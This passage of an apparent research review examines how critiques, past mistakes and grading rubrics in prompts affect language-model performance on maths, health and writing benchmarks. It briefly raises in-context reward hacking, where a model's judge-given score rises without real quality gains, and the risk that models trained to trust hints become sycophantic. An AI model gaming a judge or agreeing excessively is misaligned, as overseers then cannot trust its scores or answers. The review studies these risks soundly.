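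Faulty scoring is one possible cause. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common evaluation software took the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. This marked many correct answers wrong, mostly when the prompt had no examples to show the expected format. After they fixed it, worked examples gave Qwen2.5 models no real advantage over a prompt without any, although some older and weaker models still benefited. The LEAP team had a similar problem with a rival method that also showed wrong answers. Extracting the final answers more accurately changed that method's GSM8K scores by more than 10 points and removed its advantage.

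There is no direct evidence that this happened with CritICL. Its prompts ask for the answer in a box, but the appendix omits the baselines' prompts, so readers can't compare them. Five correct examples would also show the model the right format, so the 3-point gain over that baseline is more credible than the 13-point gain over no examples.

The competition scores add little evidence either way. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that one question is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. Wu and colleagues say they generated answers without randomness, but one pass through 30 questions can't produce CritICL's score of 26.5% on AIME 2024, since eight correct answers would give 26.7%. They may have used larger sets or averaged several runs, but they mention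 neither. Their 95% confidence interval for that score, ±7.9 points, is also about half as wide as it should be for 30 questions.

In the team's own significance tests on the 72B model, static CritICL significantly outperformed the best baseline on MATH (0.8 points, p = 0.018), but not on GSM8K or any of the competitions. This small difference is the strongest evidence that it can outperform voting.

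Newer models do far better on these problems. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 70% and 100% on AIME 2025 over 50 runs, compared with 24.6% for Qwen2.5-72B using static CritICL. *p1* (2026) reports 50.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose prompt contained no past mistakes, only an instruction to reason messily, with wrong guesses and dead ends. CritICL's gains may not carry over to models that make fewer or different errors.

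### Other model families and subjects

Mistakes from a different model family helped about half as much as mistakes from the model's own family. Averaged over GSM8K, MATH and AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.8 with correct examples, 70.3 with Llama mistakes and 71.6 with Qwen mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, but its scores are hard to trust. With mistakes from its own family, it solved 76.1% of MATH problems in this experiment but 67.2% in the main one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

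Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 59.4% without examples, 68.6% with five correct examples, 71.8% with the best majority vote and 74.4% with static CritICL. This time the 59.4% baseline is suspiciously high, since Qwen lists 46.7% for the same model.

Mistakes in mathematics were almost as useful for the science questions as mistakes in science, with scores of 72.6% and 74.4% respectively. Science mistakes were also almost as useful as mathematics mistakes for the mathematics questions. On MATH and AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 56.3% with correct mathematics examples, 58.4% with critiqued science mistakes and 59.7% with critiqued mathematics mistakes. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from general warnings, such as those about overlooked conditions or skipped steps, and less from advice about a particular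 formula.

### Critiques, selection and the critic's knowledge

Wu and colleagues changed the contents of the prompt for Qwen2.5-72B to find out which part of the method matters. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025.

| Examples in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five fixed correct examples | 56.8 |
| Correct examples retrieved from the training set | 57.4 |
| Wrong answers without critiques | 57.3 |
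| Critiques not matched to error types | 57.7 |
| Critiques retrieved with shuffled error labels | 57.8 |
| CritICL, static | 59.9 |

Shuffling the labels left the critiques intact but removed about 2 of the 3 points that CritICL gained over correct examples, so most of the gain depends on selecting mistakes by error type. It may also depend on the critiques, but the paper doesn't say whether the wrong answers shown without critiques were still matched by type. If they were, critiques added 2.6 points when the mistakes were well chosen, which would fit with Alazraki and colleagues' finding that critiques of unselected mistakes added little.

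Selection had an even larger effect in a second experiment. Five critiqued mistakes chosen at random averaged 44.0, and mistakes from similar questions did no better, at 44.2. Static CritICL averaged 49.3. The caption names the 72B model, but the CritICL scores are from the 32B model, which averaged 46.4 with five correct examples. Badly chosen critiques were therefore worse than correct examples on the 32B model, though slightly better on the 72B model. These results give anyone who retrieves past feedback by question similarity a reason to at least compare it with retrieval by error type.

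The remaining possibility, that GPT-4o-mini passed on mathematical knowledge the larger models lacked, seems unlikely for the Qwen models. Qwen lists GPT-4o-mini at 70.2 on MATH, below both large Qwen models and below the 7-billion-parameter model (75.5) whose mistakes it criticised. GPT-4o-mini also wrote its critiques without reference answers, so some of them are probably wrong. Wu and colleagues found that its error labels agreed with human labels almost as well as two humans agreed with each other, but they did not report a similar check of the critiques.

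In LEAP, GPT-4 improved with principles it had written itself, so a stronger critic isn't always necessary, although GPT-4 did have the correct answers when it wrote them. Nor does a stronger critic always help. With principles written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B's GSM8K score fell from 52.5% to 49.8% for the low-level principles and to 51.0% for the high-level ones. The team concluded that the model could not follow the advice. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model criticise a stronger model's answer, then compares the rewritten answer with the results of extra sampling. However, this tests revision, whereas CritICL is a method for transfer.

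A direct test would keep CritICL's five wrong answers and vary only the text shown with them. One prompt would include GPT-4o-mini's critiques, another critiques written by the model being tested, and a third only the name of each error type. If the names worked as well as the critiques, a short list of common errors might replace all five examples and remove most of the 3,900 tokens.

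## Adding past grading criteria

A rubric lists everything that earns or loses points, including points that no earlier answer missed, whereas a list of common errors covers only mistakes found in earlier answers. General criteria drawn from earlier health questions improved GPT-5's answers to new ones. In a small test on writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned much of a hidden rubric from a judge's critiques. However, some of these gains probably came from giving the model criteria that the test used. No published experiment appears to compare past criteria and critiques with correct examples.

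### What a rubric adds to a critique

The critique of the heart-drug answer named one fault, the missing absolute effect. A model that fixed only this fault would score 4 out of 5. It could also lose points it already had, for instance by dropping the placebo group. The rubric guards against both problems because it also lists the uncertainty and the comparison group. Yen and colleagues found that some revisions addressed every item of feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

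The weights matter when an answer has limited space. With room for two of the three items, naming the comparison group and giving the absolute effect earns 4 points, while any other pair earns 3. Weights can also be negative. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, doctors wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the scoring rule:

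score = (points for every criterion the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points).

Negative scores count as 0. Suppose the heart-drug rubric also took off 2 points for saying the trial proves that the drug works. An answer that earned 2 points for mentioning the placebo group and made this claim would score 0, and a critique about the absolute effect would not indicate why.

Access to the criteria also makes a critic more useful. Yen and colleagues had five models retry 30 tasks each from their domain-reasoning benchmark. They then took the requirements that the first answer failed and measured what share of them the best later answer met.

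| What the model received before retrying | Failed requirements fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a failing verdict | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Feedback from a critic without the rubric helped no more than another attempt. The advice may have been sensible, but it did not match the grader's criteria. These figures measure revision, though, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a different task.

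### Three ways to expose the criteria

A rubric written for one question usually mixes general standards with facts about that question. For the two drug trials, they separate like this:

| General standard | Heart-drug version | Antidepressant version |
|---|---|---|
| Names the comparison group | Says that the other patients took a placebo | Says that the other patients took an older drug |
| Gives the absolute effect | Says that the risk was 2 percentage points lower | Says that the risk was 3 percentage points lower |
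| States the uncertainty | Gives a range of 0.1 to 3.9 points and reports some evidence of a benefit | Gives a range from 4 points worse to 10 better and reports no clear benefit |

A prompt for the antidepressant question can expose the criteria in three ways:

- It can show the question's own criteria, as in the last column.
- It can show criteria from earlier questions, either in their original wording or as general standards.
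- It can contain only critiques of earlier answers, so that the model has to infer the criteria.

The antidepressant column contains the answer, so a model that reads it can report a difference of 3 points and no clear benefit without doing any calculation. The facts in the heart-drug column belong to the wrong trial. The general standards are the safest to reuse because they describe what to work out without giving the result.

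Real criteria often contain this kind of detail. One HealthBench criterion for a question about mild ear pain lists the causes a good answer should mention, including infections, earwax and swimmer's ear. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) includes a prompt that has GPT-4.1 write criteria from a question and its ideal answer, so facts from the answer can easily end up in the criteria.

Showing the model a task's own criteria is reasonable if the user has them, as a student does when a teacher hands out the marking scheme. But the resulting gain measures how well the model follows a checklist, so it is not evidence that past grading helps with new questions that have no rubric yet.

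### A task's own criteria or its reference answer

Some graders have both a rubric and a reference answer for the same question. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, compared the two on HealthBench. They put one or the other in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt and measured how much it changed the model's next-token predictions. On answers the model had written with neither in its prompt, the rubric changed the predictions 1.7 times as much as the reference answer did.

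Putting the reference answer in the prompt mainly encouraged the model to copy it. The model then gave each token of the reference answer, on average, about 3.3 times the probability it gave to tokens in other good answers. With the criteria in the prompt, the reference answer's tokens were only about half as probable as those in the other good answers. GPT-4.1 wrote those other answers, and its style may be easier for the model to predict. The results support the earlier worry that a reference answer mixes content that earns points with wording that doesn't.

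The team then trained models to make the same predictions without the extra text in the prompt. On 2,500 new conversations, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with criteria scored 0.215, compared with 0.172 for the best version trained with reference answers and 0.169 for the original model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.213, 0.134 and 0.141.

Training changes a model's weights, so these scores don't measure in-context learning. Still, they suggest that criteria are more informative than a single good answer when many answers are acceptable, as in health advice. The advantage may not extend to arithmetic, where every correct solution to a problem ends in the same number. Bablani and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for poor criteria, or for criteria that differ from what the grader rewards.

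### General criteria from earlier health questions

The best evidence on reusing criteria comes from Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*. They condensed HealthBench's question-specific criteria into a short general list:

1. They took the criteria for one group of HealthBench conversations, called health data tasks, which includes jobs such as writing up clinical notes.
2. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings. For example, a ban on inventing laboratory results and a requirement to preserve a patient's details belong together, because both are about staying faithful to the evidence.
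3. Experts corrected the groups and removed outliers, which left 29 general criteria.
4. For each new question, a language model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5. The prompt includes only those above a fixed threshold, which is 11.5 criteria on average.

GPT-4.1 then graded the answers on the doctors' original criteria for each question, which were not in the prompt. These are GPT-5's scores on the health data tasks, out of 100:

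| Aspect of the answer | No added criteria | Selected general criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| Context awareness | 22.5 | 49.7 |
| Instruction following | 73.7 | 77.6 |
| Completeness | 57.3 | 59.3 |
| Communication | 54.2 | 65.2 |

Context awareness improved by far the most. It includes noticing when important information is missing, which several of the 29 criteria require. Accuracy and completeness improved much less, as one would expect from general standards that contain few medical facts. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave similar scores.

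Selecting relevant criteria raised scores considerably. GPT-5 scored 48.6 overall with all 29 criteria in the prompt and 59.7 with only the selected ones. Selection also helped GPT-4.1 and o3, with improvements of 3 to 17 points across all three models and three test sets. This makes sense because some criteria suit only certain patients. For example, one of the 29 calls for a combination therapy (several treatments together), which is good advice for some patients but could be dangerous if applied to everyone.

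The test on health data tasks may have been less independent than it looks, because the team probably built its general list of criteria from the rubrics of all the conversations, including those it later used for testing. Yang and colleagues checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups and describe these as 10% of the total, which implies about 5,000 criteria. The full set of 477 conversations, with roughly 10.5 criteria each, also has about 5,000. Three of the 29 criteria in the general list contain instructions to a grader, such as "mark criteria met = true", which suggests that the team copied them almost unchanged.

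CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of clinical safety and effectiveness with its own rubrics, is a fairer test. Yang and colleagues report that their criteria also helped GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 on this benchmark. They did not compare the criteria with correct examples, so a few well-written clinical notes might have helped as much.

A system could also adapt old criteria to each question. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) retrieves the three most similar earlier cases along with related criteria, and has a model write new criteria from them. Its prompt forbids copying the old ones word for word. This should keep most facts about earlier patients out of the new criteria, but a model that doesn't know the right treatment could write a criterion that requires the wrong one.

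### Inferring hidden criteria from critiques

Gallego created the Rubric Feedback Bench dataset to test whether a model can learn criteria it never sees. It has 42 scenarios in five categories, and the scenarios in each category share a rubric. The scenarios include film criticism, deliberately chaotic prose, conversations that call for a particular personality, and moral dilemmas that the model must resolve by appealing to consequences or duties.

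The model works through a series of tasks. For each one, it lists the files in its notes folder, opens any that look relevant and writes its answer. A judge grades the answer against the hidden rubric and returns a critique with a score. The model then saves general advice for later tasks, either in a new file or by editing an old one.

The chaotic prose category shows how much a model can learn from a critique. Its rubric rewards invented words and broken syntax, and treats perfect grammar as a failure. After a review scored 0 out of 10, the model noted that this user did not want traditional reviews and listed the features to include instead. Gallego reports that scores rose from 0 to as much as 9.2 once the model used its notes.

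The main experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on three tasks from each category, or 15 tasks per model. Gallego compared models that received feedback with models that had the same tools but no feedback, and with models that criticised their own drafts against the rubric and then rewrote them. The self-critique models could therefore see the criteria for the current task. Gallego reports the results only as curves. The models with feedback started at the same level as those without it and matched or beat the self-critique models after two rounds, with Claude improving the fastest.

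In a second experiment, Claude received twelve tasks from different categories in random order. On the final task of each category, it averaged 0.78 (±0.10) with feedback and notes, and 0.52 (±0.25) without them. By the end, it had written eight files.

This is a promising result from very little data. With twelve tasks across five categories, there were on average fewer than two earlier tasks to learn each rubric from. If each category contributed one final score and the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 0.26 is only about twice its standard error.

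The criteria were also less hidden than they seem. One note from the experiments lists "LEXICAL ANARCHY (15% weight)", which matches the name and weight of an item in the private rubric. The judge read the whole rubric before writing its critiques and evidently passed on parts of it. The model therefore didn't have to infer every criterion from comments on its writing, and by the later tasks it was partly working from past criteria.

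The gain is also large partly because the rubrics are unusual. Few models would put fragments of computer code in a film review without being told to, so even one sentence describing the style might have raised the score considerably. The same judge also wrote the feedback and graded the later answers, so some of the improvement could be in-context reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises without a matching rise in quality.

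The experiment's most important omission is a prompt with correct examples. One high-scoring chaotic review might have taught the style as well as the critiques did, or better. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that feedback is better than no feedback on these tasks, but not that it is the best use of the prompt.

### Recovering a rubric from reviewers' comments

Many organisations have years of comments on drafts and no written rubric. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover the criteria behind such comments:

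1. A model reads the comments on a set of training documents and writes an initial rubric.
2. Given a passage on which a reviewer commented, a model uses the rubric to predict the comment, and names the criteria it applied.
3. A judge scores the match between the predicted and actual comments from 0 to 10 and explains the differences.
4. Another model revises the rubric. It can add missing criteria, split broad ones or clarify when a criterion applies.

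The system repeats the last three steps for ten rounds and keeps the rubric that does best on a separate set of documents. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. One new item covers literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. All the comments on proposals came from one reviewer, so this rubric describes only that reviewer's standards.

The team tested the final rubrics on new documents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the average match between predicted and actual comments, with separate averages for the two tasks that used real reviewers' comments and the seven that used comments a language model generated from a known rubric.

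| Tasks | No rubric | Three similar past comments | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments (2) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Generated comments (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| All nine | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The overall gain of 2 points comes mostly from the generated comments, which is unsurprising because those comments followed a fixed list of criteria. On the research proposals, the gain was only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Human reviewers may be less consistent, or the model may already know most of what they look for.

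Yoshida and colleagues also used the rubrics to improve documents. They generated poor drafts in six professional fields, had a model revise each one three times, and counted how many more of the field's reference criteria the final version met.

| Field | Comment match, no rubric | Comment match, refined rubric | Extra criteria met, no rubric | Extra criteria met, refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
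| Biology | 0.56 | 2.75 | 3.87 | 4.95 |
| Chemistry | 1.76 | 3.73 | 2.92 | 4.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.18 | 7.43 | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| Education | 1.37 | 3.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Health | 1.82 | 4.75 | 6.29 | 8.07 |
| Materials | 1.79 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 5.17 |

On average, the drafts gained 3.41 criteria without a rubric and 4.30 with the refined rubric. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from asking the model to revise a bad draft. The rubric helped in four fields but added almost nothing in cybersecurity and education.

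In cybersecurity, the rubric made Gemini far better at predicting comments but barely improved its revisions. A model can apparently learn what a reviewer will object to without being able to fix it. Perhaps the missing criteria call for facts or technical work that a rubric doesn't supply. Evaluations of a recovered rubric should therefore check both the predictions and the documents it helps produce.

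The recovered rubrics describe when each criterion applies and give examples, but they don't include weights. Comments show what a reviewer objects to, but rarely how many points each objection is worth. Bablani et al. and Yang et al. also left the weights out of their prompts, so there is little evidence on whether models write better answers when they know the weights.

### Predicting the judge's grade

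A model that understands how a judge grades should be able to predict its own grade. Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on this in *RPRA*. Before answering a question, each model predicted whether the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would call its answer "great", "ok" or "bad". These predictions were meant to let small models pass difficult questions to larger ones. The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, factual knowledge, competition mathematics, university subjects and scientific programming.

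In the in-context condition, the prompt also included a report card with the model's most common past grade on each dataset and each university subject. The report card contained no criteria, critiques or past answers. In the notation of the feedback record, it summarized many values of s.

The report card improved prediction accuracy, averaged over the datasets, for eight of the eleven models. The changes ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points for MobileLLM 0.9B to a gain of 55 for Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the judge, gained 37 points, but several other models gained or lost only a point or two.

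The largest gains probably required no understanding of the grading. A very small model fails nearly every competition problem, so it can predict its grades almost perfectly by recognising the type of question and repeating "bad" from its report card. Llama 3.2 1B's gains of 91 points on AIME 2024 and 90 on the programming questions are consistent with this strategy.

The comparison is also flawed because the two conditions used different problems. The predictions without a report card covered three-quarters of each dataset, and those with one covered the remaining quarter. The 91-point gain on AIME 2024 therefore depends on only seven or eight problems.

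A report card can thus help a model decide when to ask for help, but it contains no information on how to improve an answer. Ashley and colleagues did not test whether the answers got better.

### Criteria compared with correct examples

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model past criteria and critiques in one prompt and correct examples in another, then compares its answers to new questions. The two closest comparisons are about writing feedback.

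Part of Yoshida and colleagues' study compares grading criteria with correct examples for predicting a reviewer's comments. The examples were past passages with their actual comments. A prompt with three of the most similar examples gave an average match of 4.0, compared with 4.7 for the initial rubric and 4.9 for the refined one. Criteria therefore did better than a few correct examples on this task, but the rubric summarised all the training comments, so it drew on much more data than the three examples.

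The other is by Yuan, Liu and Gallé (2024), in *LLMCrit*, who had models comment on introductions to scientific papers, Reddit posts and Python code. They extracted 83 criteria from published style guides and wrote 332 examples, each pairing a text with good feedback on it. The prompts contained the criteria, the examples, both or neither. The score was the number of criteria on which the model gave helpful criticism or suggestions, added up over 100 texts. GPT-4's results were typical:

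| Task | Neither | Criteria | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper introductions | 542 | 983 | 666 | 656 |
| Reddit posts | 589 | 1,267 | 904 | 873 |
| Python code | 481 | 1,494 | 1,043 | 1,120 |

Criteria alone gave the highest total in 11 of the 12 model-task pairs. Adding examples to the criteria usually lowered the total. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the examples, some of which included praise, made the models less critical. Long examples also led some models to comment on the example text instead of the new text.

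However, the examples usually raised the share of helpful comments, while criteria alone lowered it slightly for most models other than GPT-4. The total favours criteria partly because it increases with the number of items covered from a fixed list, and the prompts with criteria contained that list.

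## Writing feedback that the model can act on

A model can learn what a grader wants and still fail to produce it, as in Yoshida and colleagues' cybersecurity test. A critique can help the model get from a fault in a particular answer to a better answer. This effect is clearest in experiments where models revise their answers, though the gains may be smaller on new questions. Feedback helped most in these experiments when it suggested an alternative. But even with critiques based on the correct solution, models left many errors uncorrected.

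### Listing the alternatives

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback on 50 short text adventure games. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps to reach. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and wrote another, up to four plans in total.

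In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The four kinds of feedback on this failure were:

- the program's error message, "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (the count starts at zero)
- the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest"
- the position, the text and a list of 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, written as prose
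- the same information as the prose version, in labelled fields

One of the 12 commands was to take the spork from the chest. After receiving the version with labelled fields, the model used that command in a new plan and won. This table gives the number of games each model solved, split into wins with the first plan and wins after feedback.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5 14B, first plan | Qwen2.5 14B, after feedback | Qwen2.5 14B, total | Llama 3.1 8B, first plan | Llama 3.1 8B, after feedback | Llama 3.1 8B, total |
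|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Position and text | 11 | 7 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| With alternatives, prose | 9 | 26 | 35 | 6 | 23 | 29 |
| With alternatives, labelled fields | 9 | 27 | 36 | 7 | 22 | 29 |

Nearly all the gain came from the alternatives. The models solved about as many games with labelled fields as with prose, in slightly fewer attempts. Giving them the position and text of the failed command helped them solve almost no extra games, but this is a weak test of whether location matters, because the error message already gave the position and every retry included the failed plan.

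More attempts did not make up for limited feedback. When the only feedback was the error message, neither model solved more of a set of 15 of the games with a limit of eight plans than with a limit of four.

The list of alternatives mainly taught the models which commands were legal. Of Qwen's failed games, 35 of 36 ended on an illegal command when it got the error message alone, compared with 2 of 15 when it got alternatives in prose. In the other 13, Qwen apparently wrote a legal plan that didn't reach the goal. Llama's failures followed the same pattern.

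Feedback can't help with a fault that the grader doesn't detect. In a separate programming test, all 15 of Qwen's programs passed the one visible check, so Qwen received no feedback, but one failed the hidden tests.

### When feedback leaves little to learn

The list in the spork game contained the winning command. Each new plan had room for three more commands after going east, so a model that worked through the list blindly could have tried nine of the twelve alternatives in three retries, as long as no command blocked another. Some of the gain may come from this kind of search. Ray and Goyal did not test a program that chose from the list at random, which would be a useful baseline.

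The list also applies to only one moment in one game. A more reusable lesson from the same failure would be to check whether a container is already open, and to name the container when taking something out of it. That lesson would probably fix fewer plans in the spork game, but it could help in the next game.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, went further by giving models the criteria they had failed. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other subjects, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers revised them. When Claude Opus 4.1 received the checklist items that its previous answer had missed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth answer. Without guidance, models hardly improved over the same number of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro,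 one of the best, gained 1.8 points and reached about 31%.

The jump to 98.4% mainly shows that a strong model can follow a checklist, as does any gain from showing a model the task's own criteria. The benchmark also has a setting in which the model receives only some of the items it missed and must find the rest. The model's score on the withheld items would be better evidence of learning.

All useful feedback narrows a task to some extent. The feedback is acceptable if the remaining work still requires the skill being measured. For example, a list of legal commands is fine for measuring whether a model can choose a sensible action, but not for measuring whether it knows which actions are possible.

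### How much detail to include

A verdict alone is usually not enough feedback. *CriticGEC* (2026) tested one round of feedback on Chinese grammatical error correction, using a critic trained for the task. Full critiques raised the model's score from 19.0 to 46.4 on F0.5, a measure that penalises wrong corrections more heavily than missed errors. When the feedback was only "Incorrect; please try again", which didn't identify what was wrong, the model found slightly more errors but made many more wrong corrections. Critiques from an untrained critic also made the results worse, so detailed feedback is useful only when it is accurate.

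Long critiques can also do harm. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate sentences from parliamentary debates and revise their translations after feedback. Another model rewrote each critique in a compact and a detailed version, keeping the same score, main problem and recommendation. In one example, the compact version lists the two phrases to fix and asks for a revision. The detailed version also praises the opening, quotes the German original and explains how each phrase changes its meaning.

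The compact version led to better translations than the detailed one in all 42 combinations of model and language pair, with average quality scores of 83.3 and 80.7. However, the original translations averaged 83.5 on a larger set of sentences, so even compact feedback didn't improve them. A second attempt without feedback improved them slightly. The critics were fairly small models with no reference translation, so some of their advice was probably wrong, and longer critiques gave the translator more bad advice to follow. Detail might help more when the grader is well informed. The scores come from automatic measures of translation quality, not from human readers.

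Research on reviewing scientific papers shows more precisely which details to keep. *RbtAct* (2026) instructs its judge to treat a comment as actionable if it specifies what to change, where and how, and includes something the authors can check, such as a number to report. *ActReview* (2026) separates the diagnosis of a problem from the suggested revision, which covers the same points and the expected result. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), actionability contributed more than specificity or priority to how constructive the feedback seemed, although feedback can seem constructive without leading to a better story.

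Language models often need instructions to write critiques that are specific enough to act on. In *GoodPoint* (2026), human reviewers made an average of 5.7 points per paper, whereas GPT-5.2 made 20.7 and the much smaller Qwen3 8B made 20.9. Many of the models' points were too general to act on. Asking for encouragement can also make feedback less useful. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) found that feedback written to be positive often contained plenty of praise but little advice on what to revise.

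### Good feedback that models don't use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how far models could improve with feedback from a critic that had the correct answer. A model answered a question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. There were three levels of feedback:

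1. A verdict that the answer was wrong.
2. A critique that the model wrote itself after seeing the correct answer and, for some datasets, a worked solution.
3. A critique that GPT-4.1 mini wrote from the same information.

Software masked the correct answer wherever it appeared in a critique. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and long multiplication. The models were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

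Critiques produced better results than verdicts. By the last round, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 46.7% with verdicts. On the GPQA science questions, it reached 96.5% with critiques and 85.9% with verdicts. Both versions allowed the same number of attempts, so the differences of 27 and 11 points are a reasonable estimate of what the critiques added. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to eight problems.

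The 85.9% is surprisingly low, because GPQA questions have four options and a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong.

Even with critiques, scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then plateaued. The estimated ceiling is the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the correct feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Another model, o4-mini, sorted Claude's unsolved questions from four datasets by cause. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to a failure to follow good feedback, depending on the dataset and the version of Claude. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its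 labels in a sample.

Some of this apparent resistance may be due to a lack of usable feedback. In the paper's example, Llama 4 Scout names wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The instruction in the critique is to review the historical timeline and identify the crop that came first, but the critique gives no date, place or other fact that counts against wheat. Scout answers wheat again. A critique can't fill a gap in a model's knowledge without supplying new information, and for a trivia question almost any new information may give away the answer.

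Vague critiques can't explain all the failures, however. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers written in base 16. Much of the work was already done, because the masking hid only the final sum and left the intermediate products visible. Still, no model got more than 20% of the problems right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback on this task was imperfect, but say that models should have done better with it than they did.

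The cause of the plateau remains unclear. The team found no consistent link between the plateau and a model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Making the output more random hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected worked better, but scores still fell short of the ceiling. For tasks with short answers, a system should therefore keep its own list of rejected answers rather than rely on the model to avoid repeating them.

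Switching models might also help. At least one of the three Llama models failed on each of 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of them.

### A teacher that knows the solution

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on stronger models in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. A teacher model with access to the solution, or to the results of hidden tests, gave a student model hints after each wrong answer. The teacher didn't need to be a better model than the student, because it had the extra information.

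The students were GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5, and the tasks were applied mathematics, programming contests, abstract visual puzzles and a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. All four models improved over several turns but left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 benefited more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in mathematics, where the two had nearly the same accuracy before any feedback.

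These gains would mean little if the teacher had given away the solutions, so the team searched the hints for the answer and asked a judge whether each hint revealed it. The checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases, which makes outright leaks an unlikely explanation. But a hint can also leave only a trivial step. "Subtract the 4% risk on the drug from the 6% risk on placebo" leaves only a subtraction to find the absolute effect, and a search for "2 percentage points" would miss it. A further precaution is to repeat the analysis without any feedback that leaks the answer. When *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* did this, the overall pattern of its results stayed the same.

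Several sample dialogues show Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the student, repeating a wrong answer after a hint, but the teacher's hints were sometimes part of the problem. In one dialogue, the student had to find the leading term of the solution to a differential equation. Its answer approached 0, but the correct one approached 1. The first hint rightly questioned the assumption that the solution becomes small, and the student rejected the hint. The second hint asked for a small correction to the student's solution, which would have left the leading term unchanged, so it was reasonable for the student to repeat its answer.

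Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to use feedback better. They trained it on mathematics problems in dialogues with the teacher, rewarding it only if it reached the correct answer within a fixed number of turns. For comparison, they trained another copy to solve mathematics problems in one attempt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a teacher's help in three other subjects.

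| Task | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training on dialogues raised the average by 7 points, while training on single attempts had almost no effect. Two-thirds of the gain came from the linguistic puzzles, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is less certain. Although the training changed the model's weights, the result also affects how people should write prompts, because a critique that works well with one model may fail with another that has had less training in using feedback.

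During this training, the teacher always had the solution, so the student had good reason to trust its hints. A model trained this way might also accept a wrong critique from a less reliable judge. The team raises the risk of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but did not test for it.

### Separating the feedback from the second attempt

Feedback in *Continual Learning Exam* names only the broad category of criteria that an agent failed, so it is much less specific than a teacher's hint. On average, a category covers about five criteria on the first of a task's five levels and six on the last, and the agent must meet every criterion to pass.

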